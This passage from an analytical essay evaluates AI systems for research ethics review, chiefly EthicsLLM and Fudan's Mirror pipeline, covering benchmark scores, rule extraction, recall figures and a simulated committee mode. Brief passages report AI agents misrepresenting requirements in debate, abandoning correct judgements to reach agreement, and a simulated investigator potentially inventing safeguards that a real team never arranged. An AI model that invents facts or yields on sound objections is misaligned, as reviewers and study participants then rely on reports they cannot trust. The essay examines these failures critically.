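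Retrieval is the other alternative to fine-tuning, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared the two in models with 4 billion parameters. Medical training raised accuracy by 6.8 points, to 53.3%, while retrieved passages made no significant difference. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on writing the conclusions of medical meta-analyses. The medically trained model did better without source material, but its advantage largely disappeared when both models had retrieved sources.

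The difference may come from what the search could supply. Buskila's passages were explanations of exam questions, which might not contain the fact needed to answer a new question. In *MedMeta*, the sources contained the findings that the conclusion had to summarise. Ethics review is closer to *MedMeta*, because the regulation and the dossier are both available as text. Ding and colleagues tested all the models on questions without internet access, so models scored higher for memorised knowledge, the kind that retrieval can most easily replace. Memorised rules also go out of date when a regulator changes them.

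The best argument for a small specialised model is confidentiality. An ethics office that can't send dossiers to a cloud service can run an 8-billion-parameter model on its own computer. But it could also run an untuned Qwen3-32B, which needs about four times the memory. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B scored two points below EthicsLLM's best result on general ethics and nearly two points above its best on regulation. An office that can afford the larger machine therefore gains little from the specialised training, at least on these questions.

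### Knowing a norm and applying it

Some of the questions that test EthicsLLM describe scenarios, but none requires the model to search a dossier for a problem. A model could therefore answer the invented question about assent correctly and still miss the violation in the sleep study's protocol.

*PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge and practice of clinical ethics separately, using 2,182 multiple-choice questions from textbooks for knowledge and 1,466 open questions based on published cases for practice. In one case, a team could justify either discharging a patient or using restraint, and a good answer had to explain the conflict between the patient's autonomy and welfare. A model marked the open answers against points that experts had approved. Its marks agreed with the average of three clinical experts (a correlation of 0.71) about as well as the experts agreed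 with each other (0.67).

| Model | Knowledge (%) | Practice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.5 | 40.1 |
| MedGemma 27B (trained from Gemma 3 27B) | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 49.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (trained from Qwen2.5-7B) | 66.5 | 55.2 |

Most models scored higher on knowledge than on practice, but a multiple-choice score and a share of expert points are not on the same scale. The gap is therefore weak support for Hong and colleagues' conclusion that models know ethics but struggle to practise it. Comparing models with one another is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B scored almost the same on knowledge but 13 points apart on practice.

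Medical training raised MedGemma's practice score by 24 points while its knowledge score fell slightly, and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B gained about 6 points on practice with no change in knowledge. So models can get better at applying norms without learning more of them. Knowledge scores could also rise without any gain in practice, so EthicsLLM's higher scores on questions are weak evidence that it reviews studies better. The best medical model still scored 16 points lower on practice than o3, which had no special medical training.

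A Chinese model for labour law shows a similar split. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), the fine-tuned model averaged 0.68 over twelve tasks, against 0.61 for the strongest general-purpose models, and it was better at predicting which legal provisions applied to a set of facts. But it trailed the leading general-purpose models at extracting the parties' claims and the points in dispute from a case, the two tasks closest to finding the ethical problems in a study plan.

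EthicsLLM's advantage over its base model is much larger when both judge real dossiers inside Mirror's rule-checking system than when they answer the questions. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a newer version that adds reinforcement learning from expert feedback, which rewards the model for output that experts rate highly rather than for matching a written answer. This is a more direct way to teach a model to apply norms, provided the experts judge whole reviews and notice what is missing from them. The announcement gives no test scores.

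## How does rule-based review work, and what does it add?

A model that checks a dossier for compliance can overlook a rule that applies, or it can be given the rule and still pass a document that breaks it. Mirror's expedited mode mainly addresses overlooked rules. Its software keeps a list of rules, selects those that might apply to a study, and has a language model check them one at a time.

Computer scientists have wanted to automate legal checks for decades, and in the 1980s some rewrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Translating the law into logic was the slow step. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day. Mirror extracts the rules automatically, which is much faster, but it uses a language model to reach its verdicts, whereas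 the older systems computed theirs by logic.

### From a clause to a rule

Ding and colleagues build the rule base from regulations, guidelines and institutional policies. The software cuts each document into clauses and each clause into separate rules. An invented university policy might contain this clause:

> Before enrolling anyone under 18, investigators must get a parent's signed permission and the participant's active agreement. Silence does not count as agreement. The committee may waive the participant's agreement if the study offers an important health benefit available only through research.

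The clause contains four rules. Mirror stores each rule in four parts, one of which is the deontic word, the word that marks a duty, a permission or a prohibition:

| Condition | Subject | Deontic word | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants are under 18 | Investigator | must | obtain a parent's signed permission |
| Participants are under 18 | Investigator | must | obtain the participant's active agreement |
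| Participants are under 18 | Investigator | must not | treat silence as agreement |
| The study offers an important health benefit available only through research | Committee | may | dispense with the participant's agreement |

Many documents state the same duty in different words. A funder's guideline, for example, might say that research staff shall seek the assent of minors, which means the same as the second rule. The software therefore groups rules with similar meanings, with the method Ding and colleagues used on the training questions, and merges each group into one rule.

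Merging rules is riskier than removing duplicate questions, because two rules can be close in wording and still require different things. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a similar system that merged two duties from the EU's AI Act. One required providers to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias. The other required them to record why they needed sensitive personal data and why the alternatives would not work. The two duties overlap heavily, but a provider could write the justification without having tested any alternatives. The same problem could arise with US rules on research with children, where one parent's permission can be enough for a minimal-risk study but some riskier studies need both parents'. Merging those two rules would make the requirement too strict for the first kind of study or too lax for the second.

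A model can also get the deontic word wrong. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) tested whether a small language model, Mistral 7B, could classify 443 rules from the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. The model classified 86.9% of the rules correctly but labelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. On lease contracts, it recognised almost no permissions, because phrases such as "shall be entitled to" resemble the wording of duties. In a rule base for ethics review, such an error could turn "researchers may pay participants" into "researchers must pay participants", and the system would then flag every unpaid study.

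Ding and colleagues found that the conditions were wrong more often than the other parts of the rules, so experts review and correct them. The software then arranges the rules in a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. For example, one point stands for the investigator and another for obtaining the participant's active agreement. The arrow between them is labelled with the word "must" and the condition that participants are under 18. Separate graphs hold the rules for different scenarios, such as biomedical experiments, social and behavioural research, and research on existing data.

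### The sleep study in the expedited mode

Suppose the university with this policy receives the sleep study's dossier. Mirror first reads the project's basic description and assigns it to a scenario, here biomedical research. It then identifies the subjects involved, such as the investigators and the pupils, and selects every rule in the biomedical graph that applies to any of them. The many rules selected would include the one on active agreement, as well as rules on storing samples and reporting injuries, whether or not the dossier suggests a problem there.

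For each rule, the software searches the dossier for the twenty passages closest to it in meaning. A second model then reads each passage together with the rule and picks the best five. For the rule on active agreement, these might include the paragraph about the parents' form, two paragraphs from the information sheet, and the sentence in the protocol saying that the team will enrol every pupil who does not object on the day.

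EthicsLLM then receives the rule and the five passages, and must return a yes-or-no verdict on compliance, with reasons and references to the passages. In this example, it should answer that the plan violates the rule because the team counts silence as agreement, and cite the sentence on enrolment. Finally, Mirror combines the verdicts into a report with a summary of the main risks and an appendix that covers every rule it checked.

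When a lenient model raises no objection, a reviewer has nothing to check. The appendix partly solves this problem. If Mirror wrongly marked active agreement as "compliant", its report would include passages about the parents' form, and a reviewer who looked at them could see that they contain nothing about the pupils. But reviewers may not read an appendix with a hundred such entries.

### Why Mirror keeps every rule

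Most retrieval systems would supply only the few rules that most resemble the dossier. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) shows why this can fail. In one example, a Wikipedia sentence calls Hamas a "militant organization". A similarity search returned advice on how to describe political movements, but the rule that applied was about stating disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice.

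The main test used 107 sentences that editors had flagged as breaches of Wikipedia's neutrality policy. DeepSeek-V4 fixed 32.7% of them without seeing the policy, at most 60.8% with passages chosen by similarity, and 63.5% with every extracted rule in the prompt. It did best, at 68.2%, when a model first checked each rule's condition against the sentence and kept only the rules that applied, about 21 on average. That is only five more sentences than it fixed with every rule, so the difference could be due to chance.

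These results support Mirror's choice to keep all the rules for a scenario, but they also show two weaknesses. Mirror doesn't check a rule's condition in a separate step, so EthicsLLM's single yes or no has to cover both whether the rule applies and whether the study obeys it. Mirror also relies on similarity to find evidence, though not to select rules. The sentence on enrolment contains neither "active" nor "agreement", so it could rank sixth and be left out. EthicsLLM would then receive only passages about parents and information sheets, and might well pass the study.

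### The test on 100 dossiers

Ding and colleagues tested the expedited mode on the 100 anonymized dossiers in which specialists had marked the violated rules. Three general-purpose models first assessed each dossier without rules or structured guidance. The models then replaced EthicsLLM in the pipeline, using the same rule graphs, passages and prompts. The last two columns give the results as counts per 100 real violations.

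| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 0.181 | 0.333 | 0.234 | 18 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0.153 | 0.220 | 0.180 | 15 | 54 |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0.123 | 0.184 | 0.148 | 12 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 in the pipeline | 0.458 | 0.846 | 0.595 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 in the pipeline | 0.632 | 0.679 | 0.655 | 63 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B in the pipeline | 0.552 | 0.606 | 0.578 | 55 | 36 |
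| EthicsLLM in the pipeline (full system) | 0.944 | 0.764 | 0.845 | 94 | 29 |

The full system found 31 more violations per 100 than GPT-4.1 in the same pipeline, with about the same number of false alarms. DeepSeek-V3 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than half the violations. An office that switched from DeepSeek-V3 to the full system would find about 49 more violations and have 21 more false alarms to dismiss.

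Ding and colleagues don't give confidence intervals or say how many violations the experts marked, but every row of their results except the two for Qwen3-8B fits a total of 144. If that is the total, the full system found 136 violations and GPT-4.1 in the pipeline found 91. The rough 95% intervals for recall would then be 89–97% and 55–71%, too far apart for chance to explain the difference.

A total of 144 would also mean that the full system raised 42 false alarms in 100 dossiers. At that rate, the 1,158 new studies that Mount Sinai's committees received in 2025 would have produced about 490 false alarms, which an ethics office could easily handle.

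That number is surprisingly low for a system that checks every rule that might apply. If each dossier triggered 100 rules, there would be about 10,000 checks, nearly all of them on rules the study complied with. In the test on customer-service conversations, GPT-5 failed to clear 7% of the compliant replies. The same error rate here would produce about 700 false alarms. Mirror may check far fewer than 100 rules per dossier, or EthicsLLM may be unusually good at recognising compliance. It's hard to tell because Ding and colleagues don't report how many rules were checked.

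The test also compared a limited set of models. Ding and colleagues switched reasoning mode off because they wanted transparent and reproducible results, and they did not include DeepSeek-R1, which had beaten EthicsLLM's best score on regulation questions by 16 points. The test therefore can't show whether a specialised small model beats a strong reasoning model in the same pipeline.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that most of the dossiers describe fairly standard life-science studies. High-risk clinical trials, studies at several centres and sensitive social research are underrepresented. Many of these would go to the full committee even if an expedited route existed, but sensitive surveys and minimal-risk studies at several centres can qualify for expedited review.

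### How much comes from the pipeline?

EthicsLLM is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, so Qwen3-8B's results make it possible to roughly separate the effects of the pipeline and fine-tuning. The pipeline raised F1 from 0.148 to 0.578, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.845. With the pipeline, the model caught 43 more of every 100 violations, and fine-tuning added another 39. False alarms fell from 55 to 36 with the pipeline, then to 29 with fine-tuning.

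This split is uncertain because Ding and colleagues did not test EthicsLLM without the pipeline, so fine-tuning might add more or less on its own. The Qwen3-8B rows also don't fit a total of 144 violations, so they may be averages over several runs or cover a different set of cases. However, only a very large error in those rows would change the overall conclusion.

The pipeline's share is easier to believe because all three general-purpose models improved and other researchers have found similar effects. *InformGen* (2025) describes a system that drafts consent forms from explicit regulatory rules. Its drafts met nearly all the requirements in most cases, whichever language model wrote them. In the sections on procedures and risks, a version with ordinary retrieval and prompting met only about half as many requirements and often failed to separate the experimental procedures from the rest.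 However, writing a form that follows a list of rules is easier than finding where someone else's form breaks them.

The pipeline combines several aids, and Ding and colleagues didn't test them separately. Having the rules may account for most of the gain. In the Wikipedia test, putting every rule in the prompt raised the share of fixed sentences by about 31 points, and selecting the applicable ones added fewer than five. A general-purpose model with the full rule list and dossier in its prompt would have been a useful comparison for Mirror, and much cheaper to run.

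Kim and colleagues tested their system on Korean privacy cases, removing parts of it one at a time. The system has GPT-5 translate the law into program code with a checklist of questions, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B answers the questions about each case. One step rewrites the general questions to fit the case, for instance as questions about who had to act and by when. Removing this step lowered recall by 38 points. Mirror searches with the general rule and has no comparable step, so it might gain from adding one.

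Kim and colleagues also tried the method on American telemarketing rules and tax law. Qwen2.5-7B alone was right on 44.6% of the telemarketing cases and 40.3% of the tax cases. With the code, it reached 92.0% and 82.7%. But GPT-5 without the code was right on 90.7% and 78.8%, so the explicit rules mostly brought a weak model up to the level of a strong one. The same could be true of Mirror's pipeline, whose general-purpose models are now old. If so, its main benefit would be letting a hospital use a model small enough to run on its own computers. However, Kim and colleagues' cases stated the facts, and a strong model might still need help finding them in a dossier.

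### The unexplained gain from fine-tuning

EthicsLLM's lead over GPT-4.1 in the pipeline is odd. The two models scored less than three points apart on questions about general research ethics, but their recall on the dossiers differed by 31 points. Yet Ding and colleagues did not train EthicsLLM further on dossiers and used only prompts to adapt it to review.

All the models in the pipeline had the same rules and passages, so for at least 45 of the violations, GPT-4.1 passed the study on the same material that EthicsLLM used to reach the correct verdict. The tests on the AI Act and on trial reports showed the same leniency. EthicsLLM reported more violations than GPT-4.1 (178 to 134, if the total is 144). Its precision was also higher, although a lower threshold for reporting violations would normally reduce precision.

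EthicsLLM may have learned what reviewers count as a breach from thousands of questions about regulations. Ding and colleagues may also have written the prompts with EthicsLLM in mind and used them unchanged for the other models. Or the regulations in the training data may overlap so much with the rule base that EthicsLLM was in effect trained on the rules, which would help it less at an institution with different ones. Without an analysis of the cases where the two models disagreed, any of these explanations is possible. An office would be wise to run both models on its own past dossiers before choosing the small one.

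### Did the unaided models get a fair test?

The pipeline ties every verdict to a specific rule, so its verdicts are simple to compare with the experts' labels. An unaided model writes free text, so someone has to decide whether its remarks match the labels. For example, GPT-4.1 might write that the sleep study's "recruitment procedure may put pressure on pupils", when the labelled violation is of the rule on active agreement. A strict marker would decide that these don't match, and would count both a missed violation and a false alarm against the model.

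Ding and colleagues say that experts judged the results, but they don't explain how the experts matched free text to labels. The possible effect is large. With 144 labelled violations, the scores for unaided GPT-4.1 imply 100 findings, of which 22 counted as correct. Suppose that 30 of the other 78 described a labelled violation in vaguer words. Accepting them would raise the number of correct findings to 52:

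F1 = 2 × 52 / (100 + 144) = 0.43

The original F1 was 0.18. The pipeline would still be better, at 0.655, but its advantage would shrink by about half. The figure of 30 is invented, and someone who didn't know the labels could replace it with a real one by reading the model's reports.

The total of 100 findings is suspicious because it averages exactly one per dossier. When GPT-4o and Claude reviewed the plan to study "Sephora Kids" videos, every report raised between six and nine issues. Differences between the models probably don't explain such a large gap. The prompt may have asked GPT-4.1 for only the main violation, or the experts may have counted only findings that named a rule. If each dossier allowed only one finding, even a perfect model could have found at most 100 of the 144 violations.

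The unaided model in the Korean privacy test had the opposite fault, high recall with many false alarms. So models without a rule base don't always have low recall, and their recall probably depends a lot on how the tester words the question. EthicAlly, which also had no rule base, found 24 of 25 planted flaws with a long structured prompt. The flaws in its test were easier to find and the marking was more generous, but an unaided GPT-4.1 with a prompt of that quality would have been a fairer comparison for Mirror.

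Apart from the matching, the answer key itself favours the pipeline. The experts labelled violated rules, so a sound ethical objection that no rule covers would count as a false alarm. If they chose the labels from Mirror's own rule base, the key also couldn't include violations of rules missing from it. The full system's recall of 94% would then be a good measure of how well it applies its existing rules, but it wouldn't measure gaps in the rule base.

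### Rules with the wrong scope

A wrong condition in a rule is worse than an ordinary mistake by a model because it affects every later dossier. If the software dropped "participants are under 18" from the rule on parental permission, Mirror could flag every study of adults. If it copied too much context and stored "participants in a drug trial are under 18", the sleep study would pass without a warning. However, an expert needs to correct the rule only once to fix it for all later studies.

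Kim and colleagues show how much a rule's conditions matter. One method they tested stores each rule as a subject, a deontic word (such as "must") and an action, which is Mirror's format without the condition. On the AI Act, it reached an F1 of 69.0%, compared with 46.0% for a plain prompt. On Korean privacy law, which has far more conditions for each duty, it scored 29.4%, no better than the plain prompt. Kim and colleagues' own system, which checks whether a provision applies before it checks compliance, reached 55.3%.

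Even a correct condition can fail if it is separated from the rule it limits. In the invented policy, the last rule lets the committee waive a participant's agreement in some studies. This limits the rule on active agreement, but Mirror's four parts have no place to record that connection. Suppose a hospital wants to test the only promising treatment for a severe childhood disease, and the committee has decided that a child's refusal should not be final. Mirror might still report a violation because it checks the rule on active agreement by itself.

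Other systems record such links. Horner and colleagues use a logic in which one rule can take priority over another. Kaewsawee and colleagues label exceptions with the rule they override, for example where a registrar may waive a requirement in cases of hardship. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for feedback on proposed American regulations, stores thresholds, conditions and exceptions as separate units under the duty they modify. Mirror could use any of these formats, but a language model would still have to apply several linked rules correctly, which can be hard even with the right rules in the prompt. In Sun and colleagues' test on the rules for basketball transfers, where several rules often interact, DeepSeek-V4 answered 44.2% of the problems correctly when given the selected rules and 42.9% when given none.

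Software can also miss a rule because of the rule's subject. The American rule on assent requires the committee to find that the study makes adequate provision for assent. Software that kept this wording would store the committee as the subject. Mirror selects rules by the subjects it identifies in the application, such as investigators and participants, so it might never select this one. An expert would have to rewrite the rule as a duty of the investigator.

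A study can also belong to more than one scenario. The sleep study is biomedical because of the saliva tests and behavioural because of the questionnaires. If Mirror selected only the biomedical graph, it would miss any rules on school surveys that appear only in the behavioural graph. Fudan University says that version 2.0 has calibrated rules for two scenarios, basic research and medical AI, and that rules for other areas, including organ transplantation, are still in development. This suggests that the need for expert work on the rules, which automatic extraction was supposed to reduce, still limits how many areas the system can cover.

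### What a list of rules can't catch

The simplest defect in the sleep dossier is the missing statement about future use of the samples. A rule base ensures a check for this statement, which an unaided model might omit. But the search always returns five passages, even if the dossier contains nothing relevant, and EthicsLLM has to determine from those five whether the statement is missing from the whole form. If the search misses the paragraph containing the statement, a complete form will look the same as a defective one.

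Kim and colleagues let their system answer "absent" as well as "true" or "false", which gives a reviewer a list of facts to look up. They concede that "absent" could still mean either that the document lacks the fact or that the search missed it. In their system, an absent fact doesn't count towards a violation, since a regulator has to prove its case. An ethics committee would need the opposite default for consent forms, because the applicant must show that the form is complete.

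Contradictions, such as the mismatch in the number of saliva samples, are harder to catch for a system that checks one rule at a time, because the protocol and the information sheet could each satisfy every rule on samples and still give different numbers. A rule requiring the documents to agree would help only if the search returned both passages, and the wording of such a general rule is a poor query for finding sentences about saliva.

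New regulations should be easier to handle. Mirror periodically collects new policies and adds their rules to its rule base, which Ding and colleagues consider an advantage because it requires no retraining. But this works only if EthicsLLM follows the rule in its prompt over the older regulations it learned in fine-tuning. Four other open models rarely changed their verdicts when testers reversed the supplied rule. If EthicsLLM behaves the same way, it could write a report that cites the new rule but applies the old one. Nobody seems to have tested this, although a test would need only a few edited rules and the existing dossiers.

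Some rules also leave the decision to the reader's judgement. The Common Rule's requirement that risks be "reasonable in relation to" the benefits fits the four-part format, but deciding whether a study meets it is a moral judgement, and five short passages are not much to base one on. The gene variant in the sleep study raises a similar problem. A rule can require the consent form to say whether the pupils will receive their results, and Mirror could check that it does, but the form would pass whether it promised to tell every fifteen-year-old about the variant or none of them.

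## Does a simulated committee notice more than a single model?

Ding and colleagues designed Mirror's committee mode for questions that no rule settles, such as what to do about the gene variant in the sleep study. Agents play the members of an ethics committee, review the dossier separately and then question a simulated lead investigator. In two published cases, this mode raised a concern that GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model had both missed, but it is much less clear that the committee was the reason.

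### How the committee works

The roles come from China's national rules on the ethics review of medical and life-science research. These require members from the life sciences, medicine, ethics and law, as well as experts in the relevant research field and people from outside the institution. Mirror has one expert agent for each of these six categories. The agent for the research field is called the "disciplinary expert". A "social representative" fills the outsider role and considers fairness, social effects and the protection of vulnerable groups. The rules also call for gender diversity, so the software gives each expert a gender at random. A secretary agent runs the process, and another agent plays the principal investigator, the researcher who leads the study.

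In the first phase, each of the six experts independently assesses the proposal on ten dimensions: risk minimisation, scientific validity, informed consent, data protection, justice, vulnerability, conflicts of interest, compensation, accountability, and coordination between jurisdictions. EthicsLLM supplies the ethical guidance. Mirror then turns the assessments, up to 60 in total, into a list of concerns.

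The relevant expert then discusses each concern with the simulated investigator, who can explain the plan, defend it or offer a safeguard. The discussion can last several rounds, up to a fixed limit, and the expert decides whether the answers have resolved the concern. Ding and colleagues call this a debate, but the experts don't seem to talk to one another. If the investigator offered the medical expert an illegal safeguard, the legal expert would have no chance to object.

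Finally, the secretary writes a report that lists the unresolved concerns, names the field of expertise behind each one, and recommends changes, extra safeguards or further review. If the experts can't agree, the report records their different views. The secretary is a non-voting member, but the paper doesn't describe any vote.

### Two cases out of ten

Ethics experts judged whether each system found the important issues in the ten fictional proposals, discussed them coherently and gave usable recommendations. The paper describes two of the cases.

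One proposal was for a survey of families with a hereditary disease, including family trees and optional genetic tests. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 both raised consent, privacy and the security of genetic data. Neither mentioned that the tests might show that a child is not biologically related to one of the parents. Mirror's genetic-medicine expert raised this possibility, although nothing in the dossier suggested it. The simulated investigator had no clear plan for disclosing such a finding or supporting the family, so Mirror listed the concern as unresolved.

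The other proposal was a trial of a traditional herbal formula for a chronic condition. Chinese law classes such formulas as both food and medicine. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 found no major ethical problems, citing the complete documents, standard recruitment criteria and suitable safety monitoring. Mirror's traditional-medicine expert asked whether anyone had evaluated the toxicity of each ingredient for these patients. The dossier had no information on interactions or on who should avoid the formula, and the investigator couldn't provide any.

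The point about parentage is useful because it is specific to the study, and a committee would certainly want a plan for it. The risk is well documented in family genetics, so GPT-4.1 very probably had information about it but didn't use it. The request for more safety data in the herbal case is weaker evidence of close reading, because it would fit almost any treatment trial. It is still reasonable here, since long use as a food is little evidence of safety in patients who may be taking other medicines.

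Ding and colleagues call the two cases representative but give no results for the other eight. They also don't report how many concerns Mirror raised in total, so the parentage concern could have been one of five or one of fifty. The ethicists who wrote the proposals deliberately included the dilemmas, so they could have listed them in advance and counted how many each system found, as Grohmann did with planted flaws.

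### What a simulated investigator can know

In both cases, the concern stayed open because the investigator agent had no answer. But this agent is a language model that has read the dossier, and it can't know about documents that a real researcher has but left out of it. Its failure to answer shows only that the dossier lacks the information, which a search of the dossier could have shown without a conversation.

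The agent can also give a false answer. Suppose the medical expert asks what the sleep study's team will do if a saliva test reveals the gene variant. The real team leader might reply that the laboratory reads only a few genes linked to sleep, which would settle the matter. The simulated one might instead say that a genetic counsellor will see every affected family. The expert could find this sensible and mark the concern as resolved, although the real team has never arranged for a counsellor. Mirror's design makes this more likely because it lets the investigator agent propose safeguards.

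As with lenient verdicts on compliance, the danger is that a wrongly resolved concern may never reach a person. The paper is inconsistent about whether the secretary's report includes resolved concerns. In the main text, the secretary consolidates the unresolved ones, but according to a figure caption, the report includes resolved ones too. If it does, and marks the simulated answers as such, a person can at least check them.

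The exchange could still help remove questions that the dossier already answers, which would spare the researcher some false alarms. For that purpose, the investigator agent should only be able to quote the dossier. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) used software to check that each quotation exactly matched the source text. With a similar check, Mirror could count a concern as resolved only if a real passage answered it, and send every other concern to the real investigator as a question.

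### What the comparison leaves open

The paper describes the systems it compared with Mirror in two different ways. The set-up section lists GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, each acting as a single reviewer with the full dossier and the same instruction template as the committee. The case studies list GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 "under identical committee configurations". DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model and DeepSeek-V3 is not, so which one was used affects how strong the comparison systems were.

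It matters more whether the rivals worked as single reviewers or as full committees. If they worked as single reviewers, Mirror differed from them in at least four ways: it had expert roles, included an exchange with the investigator, used a model trained on ethics texts, and generated far more text. Any of these could have produced the point about parentage. If the rivals ran as full committees, they had the roles and the exchange too. The difference would then have to come from the models, and we could not learn from the cases whether a committee notices more than a single reviewer.

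The experts' titles add to the confusion, because the six listed roles include neither a genetic-medicine expert nor a traditional-medicine expert. Presumably the disciplinary expert took on a specialty to suit each study. If so, someone or something chose "genetic medicine" for the family survey, and that title is itself a hint. A single model told to consider what a family genetics specialist would worry about might well have mentioned parentage.

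The difference could also be due to chance. When models reviewed the plan to study "Sephora Kids" videos, several issues appeared in only one or two of a model's five reports, so a concern missing from one GPT-4.1 report might appear in the next.

Four arrangements of the same model would separate most of these explanations:

| Arrangement | Expert roles | Exchange with investigator | Text generated |
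|---|---|---|---|
| A. One reviewer | No | No | One report |
| B. Many separate reviews, merged | No | No | Same as D |
| C. Six experts working alone, merged | Yes | No | Same as D |
| D. Full committee mode | Yes | Yes | As much as it needs |

Comparing A with B would show the value of more computation, B with C the value of the roles, and C with D the value of the exchange. To match D's length, the experts in C could recheck their own concerns against the dossier. Running all four conditions on both EthicsLLM and its base model, Qwen3-8B, would isolate the effect of the training. Ten proposals would produce 80 reports, which ethicists could mark against a prepared list without knowing which system wrote which. They should also count the useless comments.

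A matched control like C can change the conclusion a lot. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave eight copies of one model private briefs on how to divide a budget and had them talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Afterwards, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of copies that had the briefs but never talked. About three quarters of this extra shift also appeared when the copies wrote privately instead of talking, with the same number of calls to the model, so that part can't be attributed to conversation. The rest was small enough to be chance.

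### Debate against separate attempts

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) also ran a budget-matched comparison, but on simpler tasks. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, they tested 23 small models on arithmetic, school mathematics, academic knowledge and common sense. In the debates, three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers, revised twice and then voted. In the control, the same model answered nine times separately and the most common answer won, so both versions produced nine answers.

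On average, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, a debate 84.4%, and a vote among nine separate answers 84.8%. Debate was therefore no more accurate than the vote, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens because the copies kept rereading what the others had written. Nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. *Debate or Vote* (2025) also attributes most of the gains from debate to majority voting. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Qwen2.5-7B that corrected their own work in isolation scored 66.7% on a set of hard questions, while copies that debated scored 60.7%.

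In Ferreira and colleagues' test, giving the debaters personas lowered average accuracy to 81.9%. The personas were eccentric, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, so the result may not carry over to a role like legal expert. Still, a role can reduce accuracy, so Mirror's roles need testing like any other part of the system.

These tasks have one right answer and a vote can find it. In ethics review, a vote could do harm, because the member who thinks of parentage may be the only one who does. Checking a document for mistakes is a closer match, and there the evidence for discussion is better. Chen and colleagues had pairs of different models look for errors in another model's work, for instance in a mathematics problem that was supposed to meet certain requirements. They scored the results with F2, which favours recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.2 and Llama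 3.1 70B 81.7. What the pair achieved depended on the instructions:

- When the two argued opposite sides to convince a judge, the score collapsed to 56.4. The debaters made overconfident claims and misrepresented the requirements.
- When they sought consensus, it rose to 85.0. With a weaker partner, however, the stronger model tended to give up correct judgements for the sake of agreement.
- When they had to quote evidence, fill gaps in each other's arguments and concede correct points, it reached 86.3.

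Over ten repeats, collaboration beat the stronger single model by a little over two points, even when the single models used the same amount of computation. The gain disappeared when GPT-4o mini was paired with a much weaker model. Discussion can therefore help find errors, but the benefit is modest and depends on combining capable models that make different mistakes. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) likewise cites an earlier finding that debate helps most when the first answers are wrong in different ways.

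Mirror's exchange has some of the features that worked badly. The investigator agent has a study to defend, much like a debater with an assigned side, and the expert has to decide when to stop objecting. Instructing the investigator to admit gaps would make the exchange more like the collaborative version.

### Criticism that goes nowhere

Discussion helps more on hard problems. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent that could retry, using 4,181 competition mathematics problems at ten levels of difficulty. The teams scored at most about 2 points higher on the easiest levels but 10 to 20 points higher on most of the hard ones. A proposal with conflicting duties is arguably more like a hard problem, but an ethics committee, unlike a mathematics team, doesn't learn whether its answer was right.

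Useful criticism changed the answer far more often in one multi-agent design than in another. In the first design, a planner, a solver and a reviewer worked in sequence. The reviewer was usually right when it reported an error (a precision of 0.86), but its useful criticism changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered that rate to 17.5%. In the second design, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. Their criticism was less precise (0.64), but useful criticism changed the answer 93.5% of the time, and this design solved more problems.

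In the shared discussion, agents changed a correct answer 29% of the time when someone wrongly objected, compared with 8% in the sequence. They also generated about 13 times as much text as the single agent.

Mirror could lose a valid concern if the expert accepts a weak answer from the investigator or if the secretary leaves the concern out of the report. Ding and colleagues could measure both kinds of loss by having ethicists mark the valid concerns on the first list and then look for them in the final report. Evaluating only the final report can't show whether the committee never noticed an omitted problem or noticed it and dropped it.

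Models can also abandon a sound objection because others disagree. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) use the term "blind conformity" for a minority dropping its own reasoning to side with the majority. They try to reduce it with software that chooses which other models' answers each model reads. Mirror's experts start alone and later face only the investigator, so other experts cannot pressure them, but they also cannot correct a mistaken concern.

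Recorded disagreement also needs careful interpretation. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions with no right answer. The instructions for each turn set a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. Models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions, but in only 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet at least 92% of the models' final choices were the same as their initial ones. A secretary's report that "the experts disagreed" might therefore reflect a prompt telling them to be critical. The reasons for dissent are worth recording, but the amount of dissent means little.

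### Six roles, one model

Members of a human committee have different training and experience, and a lay member may know things about the neighbourhood that the doctors don't. A model has the same knowledge whether it plays a social representative or a lawyer. Does changing the role change its mistakes enough for one role to catch what another misses?

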